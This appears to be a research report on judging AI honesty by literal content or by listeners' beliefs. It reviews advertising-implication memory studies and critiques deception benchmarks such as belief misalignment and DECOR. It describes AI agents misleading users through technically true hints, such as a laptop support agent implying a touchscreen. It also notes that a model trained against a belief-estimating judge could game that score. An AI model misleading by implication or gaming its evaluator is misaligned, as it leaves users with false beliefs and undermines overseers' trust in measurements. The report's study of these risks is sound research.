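Harris and his colleagues at Kansas State University then turned to advertising, where speakers have a motive to imply more than they can prove. Harris describes a typical experiment, of the kind he first published in 1977, in which the researchers wrote 24 short commercials for fictitious products, each in two versions. In one version of a cold-pill advertisement, taking Eradicold Pills as directed "will get you through a whole winter" without colds. The other version told people to get through a winter without colds and then told them to take Eradicold Pills, but never stated that the pills would prevent colds.

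Students on an introductory psychology course heard taped advertisements that stated 12 claims and implied 12 others. They then rated 48 sentences from memory on a scale from 1 (false) to 5 (true). Half of the sentences restated the claims. The rest were false or could not be judged from the advertisements, so that "true" would not always seem to be the right answer. Harris reports that the students made the expected inferences and remembered them as facts, and that they often could not tell whether a claim had been stated or implied.

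Putting two instructions side by side is only one of the techniques he lists. An advertiser can also:

- use a hedge, as in "fights cavities";
- leave a comparison unfinished, as in "will make your clothes cleaner" (than washing them with coal dust, perhaps);
- ask a negative question that invites agreement;
- report a survey or scientific study incompletely. "75% of the doctors" would be true if the company had asked four doctors, all of them relatives of the manufacturer.

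The migraine answer is an example of the last technique. Harris also notes that an advertisement can be false without misleading anyone, as when a company promises that its jeans will make you fly off into the sunset. He concludes that literal truth is a question about language, and sometimes about law, while misleadingness is a question about how people process what they hear. Tarsney's standard for AI, proposed about four decades later, uses much the same distinction.

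Searleman and Carter (1988), in *The effectiveness of different types of pragmatic implications found in commercials*, played 16 taped commercials for fictitious products to 40 college students. Half of the claims were stated and half were implied. The students often responded to the implied claims as if they had been stated. According to the abstract, the four types of implication tested differed in how well they misled people. An evaluator who wanted to police implied claims might therefore get most of the benefit by concentrating on a few kinds of wording, which would also make it clearer to developers what to avoid.

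Harris's group also tested people in more natural settings, including at home, where they watched television programmes containing real commercials. The results were similar to those from the laboratory.

### How much of the difference people remember

"Often" and "frequently" leave open whether people lose the distinction between implied and stated claims completely or only partly. The most useful figures come from *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength of Inferences* (Harris, McCoy and colleagues, 1987). The researchers wrote a story about someone driving through traffic and seeing or hearing advertisements on billboards, park benches and the radio. It contained 16 slogans, eight with a strong claim stated outright and eight with the claim only implied. In the Alka-Seltzer slogan, for example, the product either "provides instant relief for" or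 "helps lessen" common aches and pains. Each slogan appeared in its stated form for some participants and its implied form for others.

In the main experiment, 103 students read the story, filled out some index cards, listed the products they remembered, and took two memory tests. The first test was a copy of the story with the important words missing. Students who had read the hints filled in the strong claim for an average of 1.86 of the eight slogans and the hint for 2.06. More than half the time, they left the gap blank or wrote something else. When the slogans had made the strong claim outright, students wrote it for an average of 2.17 of the eight, which was not a statistically significant difference from 1.86. On this test, hinting at a claim produced about as many memories of the strong claim as stating it did.

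The second test was multiple choice. Each question offered the original claim stated outright, the same claim implied, a different claim stated outright, and a different claim implied. For the eight slogans that had only implied their claim, students chose an outright claim 3.58 times on average, or 45% of the time. For the eight that had stated it outright, they chose an implied one 2.67 times, or 33% of the time.

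Harris and colleagues summarise this by saying that people often remembered hints as claims but seldom remembered claims as hints. People made the second error a third of the time, so "seldom" is too strong. Two years later, *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims* (Harris, Trusty and colleagues, 1989) reported a similar asymmetry and again said that the reverse error seldom occurred. In that experiment, students who correctly remembered a hint were more confident than those who correctly remembered an outright claim. So some people notice that an advertisement is hedging and remember it.

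The 1987 figures also support a more cautious reading, which is that people could tell hints from outright claims, but not well, even after a delay of only minutes. Two of the four options were outright claims, so a student choosing at random would have picked one of them 50% of the time. Students picked one 45% of the time after reading a hint, which is hardly better than chance, and 67% of the time after reading an outright claim (4.08 exactly right plus 1.25 for the wrong outright claim, out of eight). The wording made a difference of about 22 percentage points.

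### "Clinically studied" and "clinically proven"

Murphy, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Clinically studied or clinically proven?*, used almost exactly the phrase from the migraine case. They made three versions of a full-page magazine advertisement for a supplement that was supposed to sharpen memory and focus. One described the ingredients as "clinically studied", another described them as "clinically proven", and the third made neither claim. They recruited 316 people online, about half of them younger adults (average age 25) and the rest older adults (average age 72). Each person looked at one version for a minute, then spent a minute rearranging the digits of three-digit numbers.

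The participants then had to say which phrase the advertisement had contained. The options were "clinically studied", "clinically proven", "scientifically studied", "scientifically proven", and none of these. Murphy and colleagues treated "clinically" and "scientifically" as equivalent for the main comparison:

| Wording in the advertisement | Chose "proven" | Chose "studied" | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
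| "Clinically proven" | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| "Clinically studied" | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| No such claim | 50% | 36% | 14% |

Among people who saw "clinically studied", more remembered "proven" than "studied". This seems to be what a critic of the literal-content standard would predict. Murphy and colleagues warn that advertisers may be able to exploit such memory errors.

But in the last row, people who had seen no claim at all were just as likely to choose "proven", and they cannot have misremembered "clinically studied" as "clinically proven", because they never read it. They were probably guessing from what supplement advertisements usually say, and those who had read "clinically studied" may have been doing the same. Random guessing would have produced "proven" 40% of the time, since two of the five options contained it, and a mild expectation that advertisers boast about results could account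 for the rest. Murphy and colleagues say that the tendency did not differ between the groups, and that people may never have taken in the phrase. Only 26% of all participants chose the exact phrase or correctly said there was none, compared with 20% by chance, while 72% correctly remembered the ages that the product was for.

The experiment still counts against a literal-content standard, but for a different reason. Suppose a regulator made the company replace "clinically proven" with the literally true "clinically studied". Going by these figures, the share of readers who remembered "proven" would fall only from 56% to 49%, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, an evaluator could not fairly attribute those memories to the true phrase, because they were equally common without it. To change them, the company would probably have had to say something prominent about what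 the studies found.

A reader may misremember an advertisement as claiming proof and still not trust it. Participants also said whether they would buy the product, and those who saw "proven" were no more likely to say yes. Among younger adults, 29% of those who saw "proven" said yes, compared with 33% for "studied" and 38% for no claim. Among older adults, the figures were 9%, 25% and 14%, respectively.

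Unlike someone glancing over a crowded page, the shopper asked one question and received one short answer, so she would be much more likely to take in the phrase. She would therefore be less likely to forget it, but more likely to draw a conclusion from it immediately.

### When the test puts the claim in people's heads

The control group in the supplement experiment illustrates a general problem with this research, which is that a listener could pick the stronger claim in a memory test for at least three reasons. She could have inferred it while listening and stored the inference. She could have remembered the actual words and drawn the inference only when asked. Or she could have forgotten the sentence and guessed. Only the first explanation means that she left with a false belief because of what she heard.

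Fill-in-the-gap tests are especially open to this objection. Someone who had never seen the original sentence would probably complete "The karate champion ____ the cinder block" with "broke". The high rate of implied answers in these experiments must include some such guesses, and researchers can't tell how many without a comparison group that hasn't seen the sentences.

Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found evidence that people's involvement with an advertisement affects when they infer its implied claims. Highly involved consumers tended to complete unfinished comparisons while processing the advertisement, and so were deceived. Less involved consumers might complete them only when a researcher asked about them, which made it look as if the advertisement had deceived them too. For example, a customer who pays little attention to a claim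 that a detergent will "make your clothes cleaner" may not consider what it is cleaner than until she reads a question about rival brands.

This objection also applies to surveys of what an advertisement conveyed, which the FTC and the courts accept as evidence of implied claims. The survey questions could create the belief they are meant to detect. A control group that sees a neutral version of the advertisement helps, because the questions should prompt both groups equally.

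Johar's result does not help the shop much in the migraine case, though. The shopper has migraines and asked whether the remedy relieves them, so she is a highly involved consumer, the kind who would draw the inference immediately. The objection is stronger for someone who scrolls past an AI-written product description without wanting the product.

Greater involvement can also protect people from being misled. In Johar's second experiment, claims with an inconspicuous qualification deceived only the less involved consumers. People can interpret such claims correctly only if they process the advertisement in detail. A company therefore cannot assume that one wording is safe for everyone, since attentive listeners may infer too much from what a claim leaves out and inattentive listeners miss the small print.

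Some evidence also suggests that the errors are more than conscious guesses. After hearing that a flimsy shelf "weakened under the weight of the books", people often remember hearing that it broke, even when they have to choose between the two words. McDermott's *Remembering pragmatic inferences* reports an experiment in which people classified their answers as remembered, known or guessed. The false memories felt indistinguishable from the true ones. Someone who clearly "remembers" that the shelf broke would presumably repeat it to others with confidence. The experiment doesn't settle when people drew the inference, because they could construct a vivid memory during the test, but it makes it hard to dismiss the whole effect as guessing.

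The artefact objection makes the size of the effect in any one experiment uncertain, but it weakens the overall conclusion less. The supplement experiment provides little evidence that people remember implications as assertions. The experiments on testimony and taped commercials are harder to dismiss, because participants could rate a claim as indeterminate if they did not remember hearing it. But they could still have drawn the inference when they read the test sentence.

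### Delay, warnings and practice

The evidence is mixed on whether people know at first what a speaker stated and then gradually forget. Searleman and Carter report that people tested after the shorter delay were especially likely to treat implied claims as stated. In the 1987 experiments, students who took a memory test right after reading the story showed the same pattern as those who did other tasks first. But in a more recent experiment with short stories, a delay made people's recall less accurate and closer to what the original sentences had implied. Much of the confusion evidently arises within minutes, and some of it may arise while people are still listening, so an evaluator could not avoid the problem by questioning users as soon as a conversation ended.

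People do sometimes remember exact words. Keenan, MacWhinney and Mayhew (1977), in *Pragmatics in memory*, studied natural conversation and found that people had excellent memory for the wording of statements with high "interactional content", those that conveyed the speaker's intentions, beliefs or attitude towards the listener. They had no memory of the wording of statements with little of this content. Someone might therefore remember exactly how a chatbot flattered or scolded her, but not the words it used to describe a clinical trial, where exact wording usually matters more.

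Warning people seems to do little. Specific instructions did not stop participants in the mock-testimony experiment from remembering implications as fact. Harris says that students who only heard or read instructions about unwarranted inferences did no better than students who received none. By analogy, a notice above a chat window telling users to read answers carefully probably wouldn't help much either.

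Practice works better. Bruno and Harris (1980), in *The effect of repetition on the discrimination of asserted and implied claims in advertising*, gave one group detailed training in identifying implied claims and another group a comparable session on something else. Harris says that in studies of such training, participants learned the common techniques and practised spotting them in sample advertisements, and the experimenter made sure each person answered aloud at least once. He thinks this active part was very important. Afterwards, trained participants were better than the others at telling stated claims from implied ones.

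Repetition may have helped too. When Bruno and Harris played people the same advertisements again two, seven and nine days later, they increasingly recognised that the implied claims were only implied, and rated them less true than the stated ones. But they had also had several chances to work out what the test was about, so repetition may not fully explain the improvement. In a later experiment with sentences like the one about the karate champion, however, older adults who had encountered a sentence repeatedly were more likely to think they had heard the inference.

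These results show that listeners can learn to distinguish implied claims from stated ones. But a company can't reasonably expect its customers to be trained in this before they ask about a headache remedy.

### What a check of literal content misses

The 1987 figures give a rough idea of how much a ban on false statements would achieve by itself. Suppose a shop's AI assistant used to claim outright that a useless remedy works, and the ban makes it hint at this instead. If shoppers remembered its answers as the students remembered slogans, the number who recalled an outright claim would fall from about 67 in 100 to about 45. These numbers are only an illustration, because they include guesses and mistakes about which claim the slogan made. Still, they suggest that banning falsehoods would protect some people, but most of the false memories would remain.

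Evans and colleagues could accept this, since they chose the narrow standard mainly because it is easier to apply, and these experiments don't make implied claims any easier to identify. Participants had trouble telling implied claims from stated ones, which is a reason to be cautious about how well human evaluators would do it from memory, though evaluators would have the transcript in front of them.

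The findings are more damaging to the assumption that listeners can protect themselves as long as a system never states falsehoods. A shopper who thinks the assistant has already told her that the remedy works has no reason to ask the follow-up question that truthfulness amplification depends on. If the remedy fails and she complains, she will probably accuse the assistant of having said something false, and the shop can use the transcript to show that it did not. Her mistaken accusation makes it even easier for the shop to say that she misunderstood. An evaluator who counted only confirmed falsehoods would dismiss her complaint, although it was a sign of a real problem.

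None of this shows that the speaker is at fault. People remember "hit" as "broke" even when nobody is trying to mislead them, and this is usually harmless because the inference is true. If a speaker were dishonest whenever a large minority of listeners remembered more than she had stated, even an ordinary description of a karate demonstration could count as dishonest. A critic of the migraine answer must also show that the implied claim was false or unsupported and that the speaker should have foreseen the inference.

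In about fifty years of experiments, people have often failed to separate what a statement says from what it implies, such as "studied" from "shown to work." A company might once have argued that a careful customer would keep the two apart, but it is now difficult to call the mistake unforeseeable or the customer unreasonable. This supports the middle position more than it supports judging each statement by its actual effect on each listener. It gives developers a general reason to expect that users will remember strong hints as claims, without anyone having to find out what a particular user remembers.

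### Can the listener go back to the transcript?

The best reply in defense of judging honesty by literal content is that a chat user, unlike someone hearing a radio commercial, can scroll up, reread a sentence, and ask what it meant. In most of these experiments, people heard or read the material once and then had to rely on memory. A user who keeps the chat and looks back at it has the same record that the evaluator checks.

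This difference should make some of the errors correctable. A shopper who reread the answer before paying could notice that it gives no result. But having the words available is not enough. The participants in the supplement experiment had the advertisement in front of them for a minute, long enough to read it several times, and only 27% of those who saw "clinically studied" picked out that phrase two minutes later. They had no particular reason to care what it said, but a shopper who is confident that she knows what the assistant said also has little reason to reread it.

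Rereading the transcript also gives the shopper only the same words, which still leave out the trial's result, so a shopper who made the inference once may well make it again. Asking about the result would be more useful, since the transcript does not contain it.

Corrections may work better when people first try to recall what was said. In *Can we learn from errors?*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022) had 120 students memorise 30 sentences that people often misremember, such as "The baby stayed awake all night", which many recall as "The baby cried all night". Some students then tried to fill in missing words, while others just reread the sentences, half of them in the wrong form. Some students in each group then saw the original sentences as corrections. On a final test, the corrections reduced false memories more for students who had first tried to recall the sentences. A second experiment,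 which compared actively judging sentences with passively reading them, gave a similar result.

This suggests that a shop could do more with the transcript than keep it. Before an important purchase, it could ask the customer what she thinks the assistant told her, then show her the actual answer beside her own version. She would see the difference between "it works" and "it has been studied" much more easily than by rereading alone. However, the students in the experiment were correcting their memory of a sentence, and it is uncertain whether the same method would correct a belief about a medicine.

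Guillory (2009) notes earlier findings that younger adults have difficulty forgetting inferences they drew from a passage, even after they learn that the information behind them was untrue. *Pragmatics and Social Cognition in Learning and Remembering Words* reports that adults retained the meanings of new words better when they had learned them through a complex inference than when they had learned them directly. Because that experiment tested vocabulary, it only hints that a shopper might hold on to a claim more firmly if she worked it out herself. But if false inferences are hard to correct, it is better for the assistant to give the trial's result in its first answer than for the shopper to find it later.

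All of these experiments used sentences, stories, testimony or advertisements rather than answers from an AI system, and the effect could be stronger or weaker with AI answers. People know that advertisers exaggerate, and they may be less guarded with an assistant that answers their own question in a neutral tone. A long conversation also gives them far more to remember than a thirty-second commercial. But they can interrupt an assistant, and they may pay closer attention to an answer they asked for.

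A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could have people ask a shopping assistant about a product, then randomly assign them an answer that states a claim, implies it, or mentions the product without stating or implying it. The third group would show how many people "remember" a claim the assistant never made, which most of the older experiments could not show. Researchers could let only some participants keep the transcript, and test everyone both immediately and a week later. They should also ask participants how likely they think it is that the product works, because an answer can influence what shoppers buy even after they have forgotten what it said.

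## Measuring AI deception by statements and by listeners' beliefs

Researchers can ask a shopping assistant's customers what they believe, but only for a few wordings and perhaps a few hundred people. A developer may want to score tens of thousands of conversations, often before the system has any customers. Judging honesty by what listeners come to believe is therefore practical only if a cheaper method can replace most of the interviews. The best-developed replacement is a second language model that predicts what the listener believes. This looks promising for comparing systems, but the published results have too many problems to justify using it yet to decide whether a particular conversation was deceptive.

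### What existing tests check

Most tests of AI deception check statements against facts and leave listeners out. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, only three touch on true statements that mislead. (They also report that all 50 test for fabrication, but their appendix lists one, AbstentionBench, under omission alone.)

Even those three have other main subjects. WOLF has models play the party game Werewolf and records misdirection as one kind of deception. ELEPHANT tests for flattery that accepts a user's framing of a situation without asserting anything false, and PersuSafety tests for unethical persuasion.

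Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the work these tests require. To test for omission, designers have to specify what the answer should have contained, and to test for misleading truths, they have to judge what readers would infer. Evans and colleagues gave similar reasons for leaving both out of their standard. Shi and colleagues suggest that designers write a parallel version of each factual test. Designers who now check whether an assistant correctly reports that a trial took place could also check whether it gave the result, and whether its wording suggested a better result than the actual one. This would improve the tests with little extra work, but someone would still have to decide what the wording suggested.

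### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, scored conversations by their effect on the listener instead. They had language models talk to each other, with one as a speaker who knew the facts and had a goal, and the other as a listener who had no warning that the speaker might deceive it. There were four tasks:

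- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house.
- A nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks for a donation.
- Two players bargain over books, hats and balls that each of them values differently.

In the first three, the conversation is about five facts, such as whether the house has a garage. The researchers generated about 24,000 conversations using eight models as speakers. Some speakers received only the task, while others were also told to lie, to be honest, or to succeed at all costs.

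Another language model then read each conversation and guessed what the listener believed about each fact, before the speaker's first message and after each later one. Belief misalignment is the change in the listener's total error, divided by the number of messages from the speaker:

belief misalignment = (1/*n*) × (Σ|φᵢ − *b*ᵢ(end)| − Σ|φᵢ − *b*ᵢ(start)|)

Here φᵢ is 1 if fact *i* is true and 0 if it is false, *b*ᵢ is the listener's estimated belief about it, and *n* is the number of messages. A positive score means the listener ended further from the truth. In one honest conversation, the buyer starts by assuming that a house has all five attractive features, but it has no garage or basement. She ends with no errors, so the score over three measurements is (0 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67.

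Unlike Tarsney's benchmark, this formula uses the truth itself. That is reasonable here, because the researchers invented the facts and so knew them all.

One of their examples shows why they wanted such a measure. A customer wants a light laptop with a long battery life and a touchscreen. The only one on offer has none of these. The support agent says the laptop fits easily into backpacks, that most users get through a workday with "moderate use", and that its panel is "vibrant" and "responsive". When the customer asks whether that means a touchscreen, the agent talks about a streamlined interface. A model that judged the messages one at a time found none deceptive, but the customer finished the conversation believing the laptop had everything he wanted.

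### How well the score matched human ratings

To see which measure came closest to ordinary judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 20 people online to rate the deceptiveness of 60 conversations, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with belief misalignment and four other measures that also relied on a language model's judgement.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
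|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages judged false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness of the messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

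Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that belief misalignment matches human judgement best. It had the highest correlation, but the sample was only 60 conversations. A standard approximation, calculated for this report, gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.42 to 0.75 for falsehood count. The intervals overlap, and the ranking could easily change with a new sample. The difference may still be real, since both correlations come from the same conversations and a paired comparison could be more sensitive.

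Deceptive regret, in the second row of the table, takes no account of the truth, so a speaker who corrects a listener's mistakes can score as badly as one who creates them. The honest conversation about the house scored 2, near the top of the measure's usual range. Yet deceptive regret matched the human ratings almost as well as belief misalignment did. If raters were mainly responding to how far the listener's beliefs were from the truth, we would expect a larger difference between the two measures.

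The comparison is also a poor test of the literal-content standard. For the falsehood count, the judging model had to decide whether a message gave "deliberately false information". But Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid judging a system's intent, and their standard also covers careless falsehoods. An evaluator who only checked each message against the five facts might have agreed with the raters more or less often.

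And the raters judged deceptiveness, while the dispute is about honesty. Someone can call a conversation deceptive because the buyer left with a false belief, and still think the seller was honest and the buyer careless. So even a perfect correlation would show that belief misalignment tracks what people call deceptive, but not that honesty depends on listeners' beliefs.

### Errors in the estimated beliefs

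The method depends on a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs, and some of the estimates in the examples Abdulhai and colleagues chose to illustrate it are strange.

In the nutrition example, the patient first says that she would like to eat more protein but is not interested in giving up carbohydrates, drinking herbal tea or exercising. The nutritionist replies about protein only. The model then estimates that she believes only protein boosts energy. This matches her preferences exactly, so the model seems to have confused what she wants to do with what she thinks would work. Later the nutritionist calls exercise one of the most effective ways to boost energy, and the patient accepts that it has benefits but says she would still rather not do it. But the model's final estimate is that she thinks exercise does not work.

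This conversation scored 0.33, which Abdulhai and colleagues present as correctly identifying a moderately deceptive nutritionist. The score comes from two new errors. One is about carbohydrates, where the nutritionist did hedge. (The researchers had stipulated that giving up carbohydrates boosts energy, which most real nutritionists would dispute.) The other is about exercise, on which the nutritionist was clear and correct, so half of the score probably comes from misreading the patient.

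The charity example is worse. The worker says nothing about the charity's weak points, and Abdulhai and colleagues explain that the donor comes to believe, falsely, that the charity has already helped 100 children. But according to the estimates, the donor believed this before the conversation, so it added nothing to the score of 0.25. The score comes from two other changes. The donor supposedly came to believe that the charity has high administrative costs, which would make it less attractive, and stopped believing that its next project is a community kitchen, which the worker had discussed in almost every message. Human raters may well have found this worker deceptive, but the score would then match their judgment only by coincidence.

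A few examples cannot show how often this happens across 24,000 conversations. They are still worrying because the researchers chose them as cases where the measure succeeds and other measures fail.

Some independent evidence suggests that language models find this kind of task difficult. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study in which models did not reliably acknowledge that a user held a false belief. According to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, and all the models had systematic trouble with false beliefs introduced by "I believe that...". This evidence is indirect, because replying to someone who holds a false belief is a different task from estimating a person's beliefs from a transcript. But a model that tends to confuse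 what is true with what a person believes may be a poor choice for measuring the difference between them.

The estimates are also very coarse. The model had to answer with a single whole number, and in the published examples every belief is either 0 or 1. The shopper whose credence in the migraine remedy rose from 0.30 to 0.65 would presumably count as having gone from 0 to 1. If an answer had raised her credence from 0.10 to 0.45, an equal rise, the estimates would probably show no change.

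Newer models would probably make better guesses, but the speakers will have improved too, and subtler speakers are harder to score. The speakers in these experiments were models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, all old by 2026.

### What a score of 0.49 means

Without any instruction to deceive, the eight models had an average belief misalignment of about 0.41. This figure may not indicate much deception, because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 before reporting them and do not give the rule they used. Before rescaling, a positive score is supposed to mean that the listener became more mistaken. They say that raw scores in the house task generally run from about −1 to 0.5. If they stretched that range to fit, a buyer whose total error did not change would score (0 + 1)/1.5 ≈ 0.67. A reported score of 0.49 would correspond to a raw score of about −0.27,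 meaning that the average buyer came away better informed.

That rescaling rule is a guess, and a different one would give different numbers. Until the zero point is known, the scores can rank models on one task but cannot show that any of them misled its listeners.

The paper's headline figures also need care because they seem to come from different measures. The paper reports that models deceive in about 26% of turns by default, and that models trained on human feedback still deceive "at a rate of 43%". These figures match the averages over the four tasks for deception count (0.26) and belief misalignment (0.43). The 26% is the share of messages that a model judged deceptive when assessing them one at a time. If the 43% is an average misalignment score, it is not a rate.

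One way to check a measure of deception is to tell some speakers to lie and others to be honest, and see whether the liars score higher. Abdulhai and colleagues report both conditions for 31 combinations of model and task, and in 13 of these the speakers told to be honest had the higher average score. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. The researchers suggest that a model trying hard to be truthful may add so many caveats that it confuses the listener, or that it may behave like a person who is told not to think of something and then can't stop thinking about it.

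When a truthful seller appears to leave the buyer more confused than a liar would, noisy estimates of the buyer's beliefs seem at least as likely an explanation as real confusion. Someone who judges honesty by listeners' beliefs can point out that honest speakers do sometimes mislead people, but it is hard to see how a truthful description of a house with five yes-or-no features could confuse the buyer more than lies would.

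### Deceptions that disappear in the total

Some problems come from the formula itself, so better estimates would not fix them. The formula adds up the errors on all the facts, so a smaller error on one fact can cancel out a deception about another.

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a laptop has a fast processor and a 0.3 probability that it has a touchscreen. The laptop has a fast processor but no touchscreen. The assistant praises the processor accurately and calls the display "responsive". The customer's probabilities rise to 0.9 for the fast processor and 0.6 for the touchscreen.

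| | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast processor (true) | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Touchscreen (false) | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The total has improved, so the assistant would receive a good score even though it misled the customer about the touchscreen. If he wants a new laptop for the touchscreen, the accurate information about the processor does not make up for misleading him. Tarsney's definition avoids this problem because it applies to one question at a time, but it does not specify which questions to ask.

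Dividing by the number of messages would also make a talkative assistant look more honest than a brief one that misled its listeners just as much. A speaker who creates one completely false belief scores 0.5 if it takes two messages and 0.1 if it takes ten.

The formula also subtracts the errors that the listener started with, so it does not penalize a speaker for leaving a false belief uncorrected. Strictly speaking, a listener-uptake standard allows this. But the charity worker's silence about the 100 children is a typical case of deception by omission, even though the donor was already wrong about them. Shi and colleagues define deception more widely, to include output that maintains false beliefs as well as output that induces them.

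An evaluator could instead report each belief separately, or add up only the increases in error, which would give the laptop conversation a score of 0.3. But random mistakes in the estimates would no longer cancel out, so an honest speaker who discussed many facts would get a bad score just because the estimating model sometimes guessed wrong. A stricter formula therefore needs more accurate estimates than evaluators probably have at present.

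Abdulhai and colleagues also deliberately kept some inferences out of their tasks, such as when a seller truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms and the buyer wrongly concludes that it has many bedrooms. They did this because human raters would have found the results hard to judge reliably. The choice was sensible for a first study, but it removed many of the cases where a literal check and a check of the listener's beliefs would disagree most.

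### Training a model to lower the score

The paper's most practical result is that developers can train models to lower their belief misalignment score. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, and rewarded it for conversations with low belief misalignment in the house task. The trained model's average score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. They describe this as a 77.6% reduction in deception.

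In the same comparison, the reward for succeeding at the task fell from 0.53 to 0.40, about a quarter. The researchers say the training did not significantly sacrifice performance, which seems to understate the drop. But honesty may explain part of it. The facts about each house never fully matched what the buyer wanted, so a truthful seller should persuade fewer people to visit.

Supervised training on a filtered set of conversations had a less dramatic result that may be more useful to a company. It lowered the score to 0.25 and left the task reward almost unchanged at 0.52. Telling larger models to be truthful was less reliable, with one scoring 0.33 and another 0.75.

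A percentage reduction means little on a scale whose zero point is unknown, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is large compared with the differences between most of the models, so the training clearly changed something. But the reward and the final test used the same kind of score, based on a language model's guesses about what the buyer believed. A seller could lower its score by informing the buyer better, or by learning phrasing that makes the estimating model overrate the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs. It could also learn to offset a misleading remark with accurate remarks about other features. To find out which happened, researchers would need to have people talk to the trained model and then ask them about the house.

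### Checking how a text handles the facts

In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require estimating anyone's beliefs. They start from Information Manipulation Theory, a 1992 account of human deception in which people usually deceive by mishandling true information and rarely by inventing things. Its four kinds of manipulation have the same names as Grice's categories: quantity, quality, relation and manner.

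DECOR has three steps:

1. One language model breaks the background information into separate facts and gives each a weight, from 1 for background to 3 for a decisive fact.
2. Another compares each fact with the response and gives four scores between 0 and 1, for leaving the fact out, falsifying it, steering away from it, and obscuring it.
3. The system averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average over all the facts.

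In the migraine case, the background facts might be that the shop sells the remedy (weight 1), that a trial has studied it (weight 2), and that the trial found no benefit (weight 3). The assistant's answer handles the first two properly. For omitting the third, it might receive 1 for quantity, 0 for quality, and 0.33 each for relation and manner, an average of about 0.42. The whole answer would score (3 × 0.42)/6 ≈ 0.21. From the separate scores, an auditor could see that the answer left out a fact and which one it was, which is more useful to a developer than a single verdict.

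Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 responses from the model DeepSeek-R1 to scenarios that pressured it to deceive. Two experts labelled each response. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. DECOR reached 0.935 using GPT-4o and 0.974 using Claude Opus 4.6. Just asking GPT-4o whether a response was deceptive achieved 0.899, and the best competing method achieved 0.931. The main benefit of DECOR's extra work is therefore the explanation it provides rather than a large gain in accuracy.

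The method did much worse on longer conversations. On 47 dialogues about situations such as fraud and product promotion, its AUROC was 0.654, with a standard deviation of 0.064. The next best method scored 0.597. Several simpler methods scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the honest dialogues as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. An alternative to checking statements one at a time would be especially useful when an impression builds up over many turns, but there is not yet a dependable one.

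In the shorter scenarios, falsifying a fact was the least common of the four kinds of manipulation, less common than leaving facts out or steering away from them. Yet removing the quality score usually reduced DECOR's accuracy most. This suggests that a falsehood, though rarer than an omission, is a clearer sign of deception. Defenders of the literal-content standard would expect roughly this result, but a check for falsehoods alone would still miss a good deal of deception.

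Averaging is also a problem for DECOR. If an answer only leaves out a decisive fact, that fact can score no more than 0.25, because the other three of its four scores are zero. Cai and colleagues also tried using the highest score instead of the average, which usually did slightly worse. In their test scenarios, models tended to manipulate a fact in several mild ways at once, whereas a carefully worded sales answer might manipulate it in only one way.

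Cai and colleagues give an example of a deceptive response that DECOR missed. A salesperson earns a commission on Product A, but the customer has sensitive skin and Product B would suit her better. The salesperson admits that Product A "isn't specifically formulated for sensitivity like Product B" and offers to let her compare them, but still steers her towards Product A. Everything the salesperson says about the two products is accurate, and DECOR gave the response zero on every count. In another example, DECOR flagged a statement that a celebrity was taking time off to focus on "personal well-being", on the grounds that this falsely implied a health problem. The experts had labelled the statement honest, so they either did not draw that inference or did not object to it.

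DECOR still depends on a listener, because its scoring guide requires a language model to judge each time whether an omission distorts what "a reasonable interpreter" would need to understand the facts. This makes DECOR closer to the reasonable-listener standard than to a literal one, and subject to the same disagreements about who is reasonable. The two experts agreed least often about the educational scenarios, because they found it hard to separate evasive wording from a teacher's legitimate simplification.

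The high scores on single responses also come from favourable conditions. The scenarios include the relevant facts and often tell the model what to hide. In several published examples, the target of the deception is someone outside the conversation. In one, the model is told to act as a celebrity's publicist and write a tweet about an invented illness. A real shopping assistant may have only the manufacturer's product page, which does not mention the trial's result, so an auditor working from the same page would not notice that anything was missing.

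### Asking people

Instead of modelling listeners, researchers can measure what some listeners believe. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, measured people's trust in AI answers. Participants read a language model's answers to questions, with explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these judgements with how often the answers were correct and with the model's confidence, which they measured separately.

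The study measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If someone is 80% sure of each answer in a group and only 60% are right, the gap for that group is 0.2. The average gap was much larger for the participants than for the models. On multiple-choice questions this was mostly because participants were too confident, and the models' standard explanations did not help them judge how likely an answer was to be correct.

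Steyvers calls the difference between the two errors the "calibration gap". He also describes a "discrimination gap" in how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. UC Irvine (2025) reports that changing the explanations can help users judge how uncertain an answer is.

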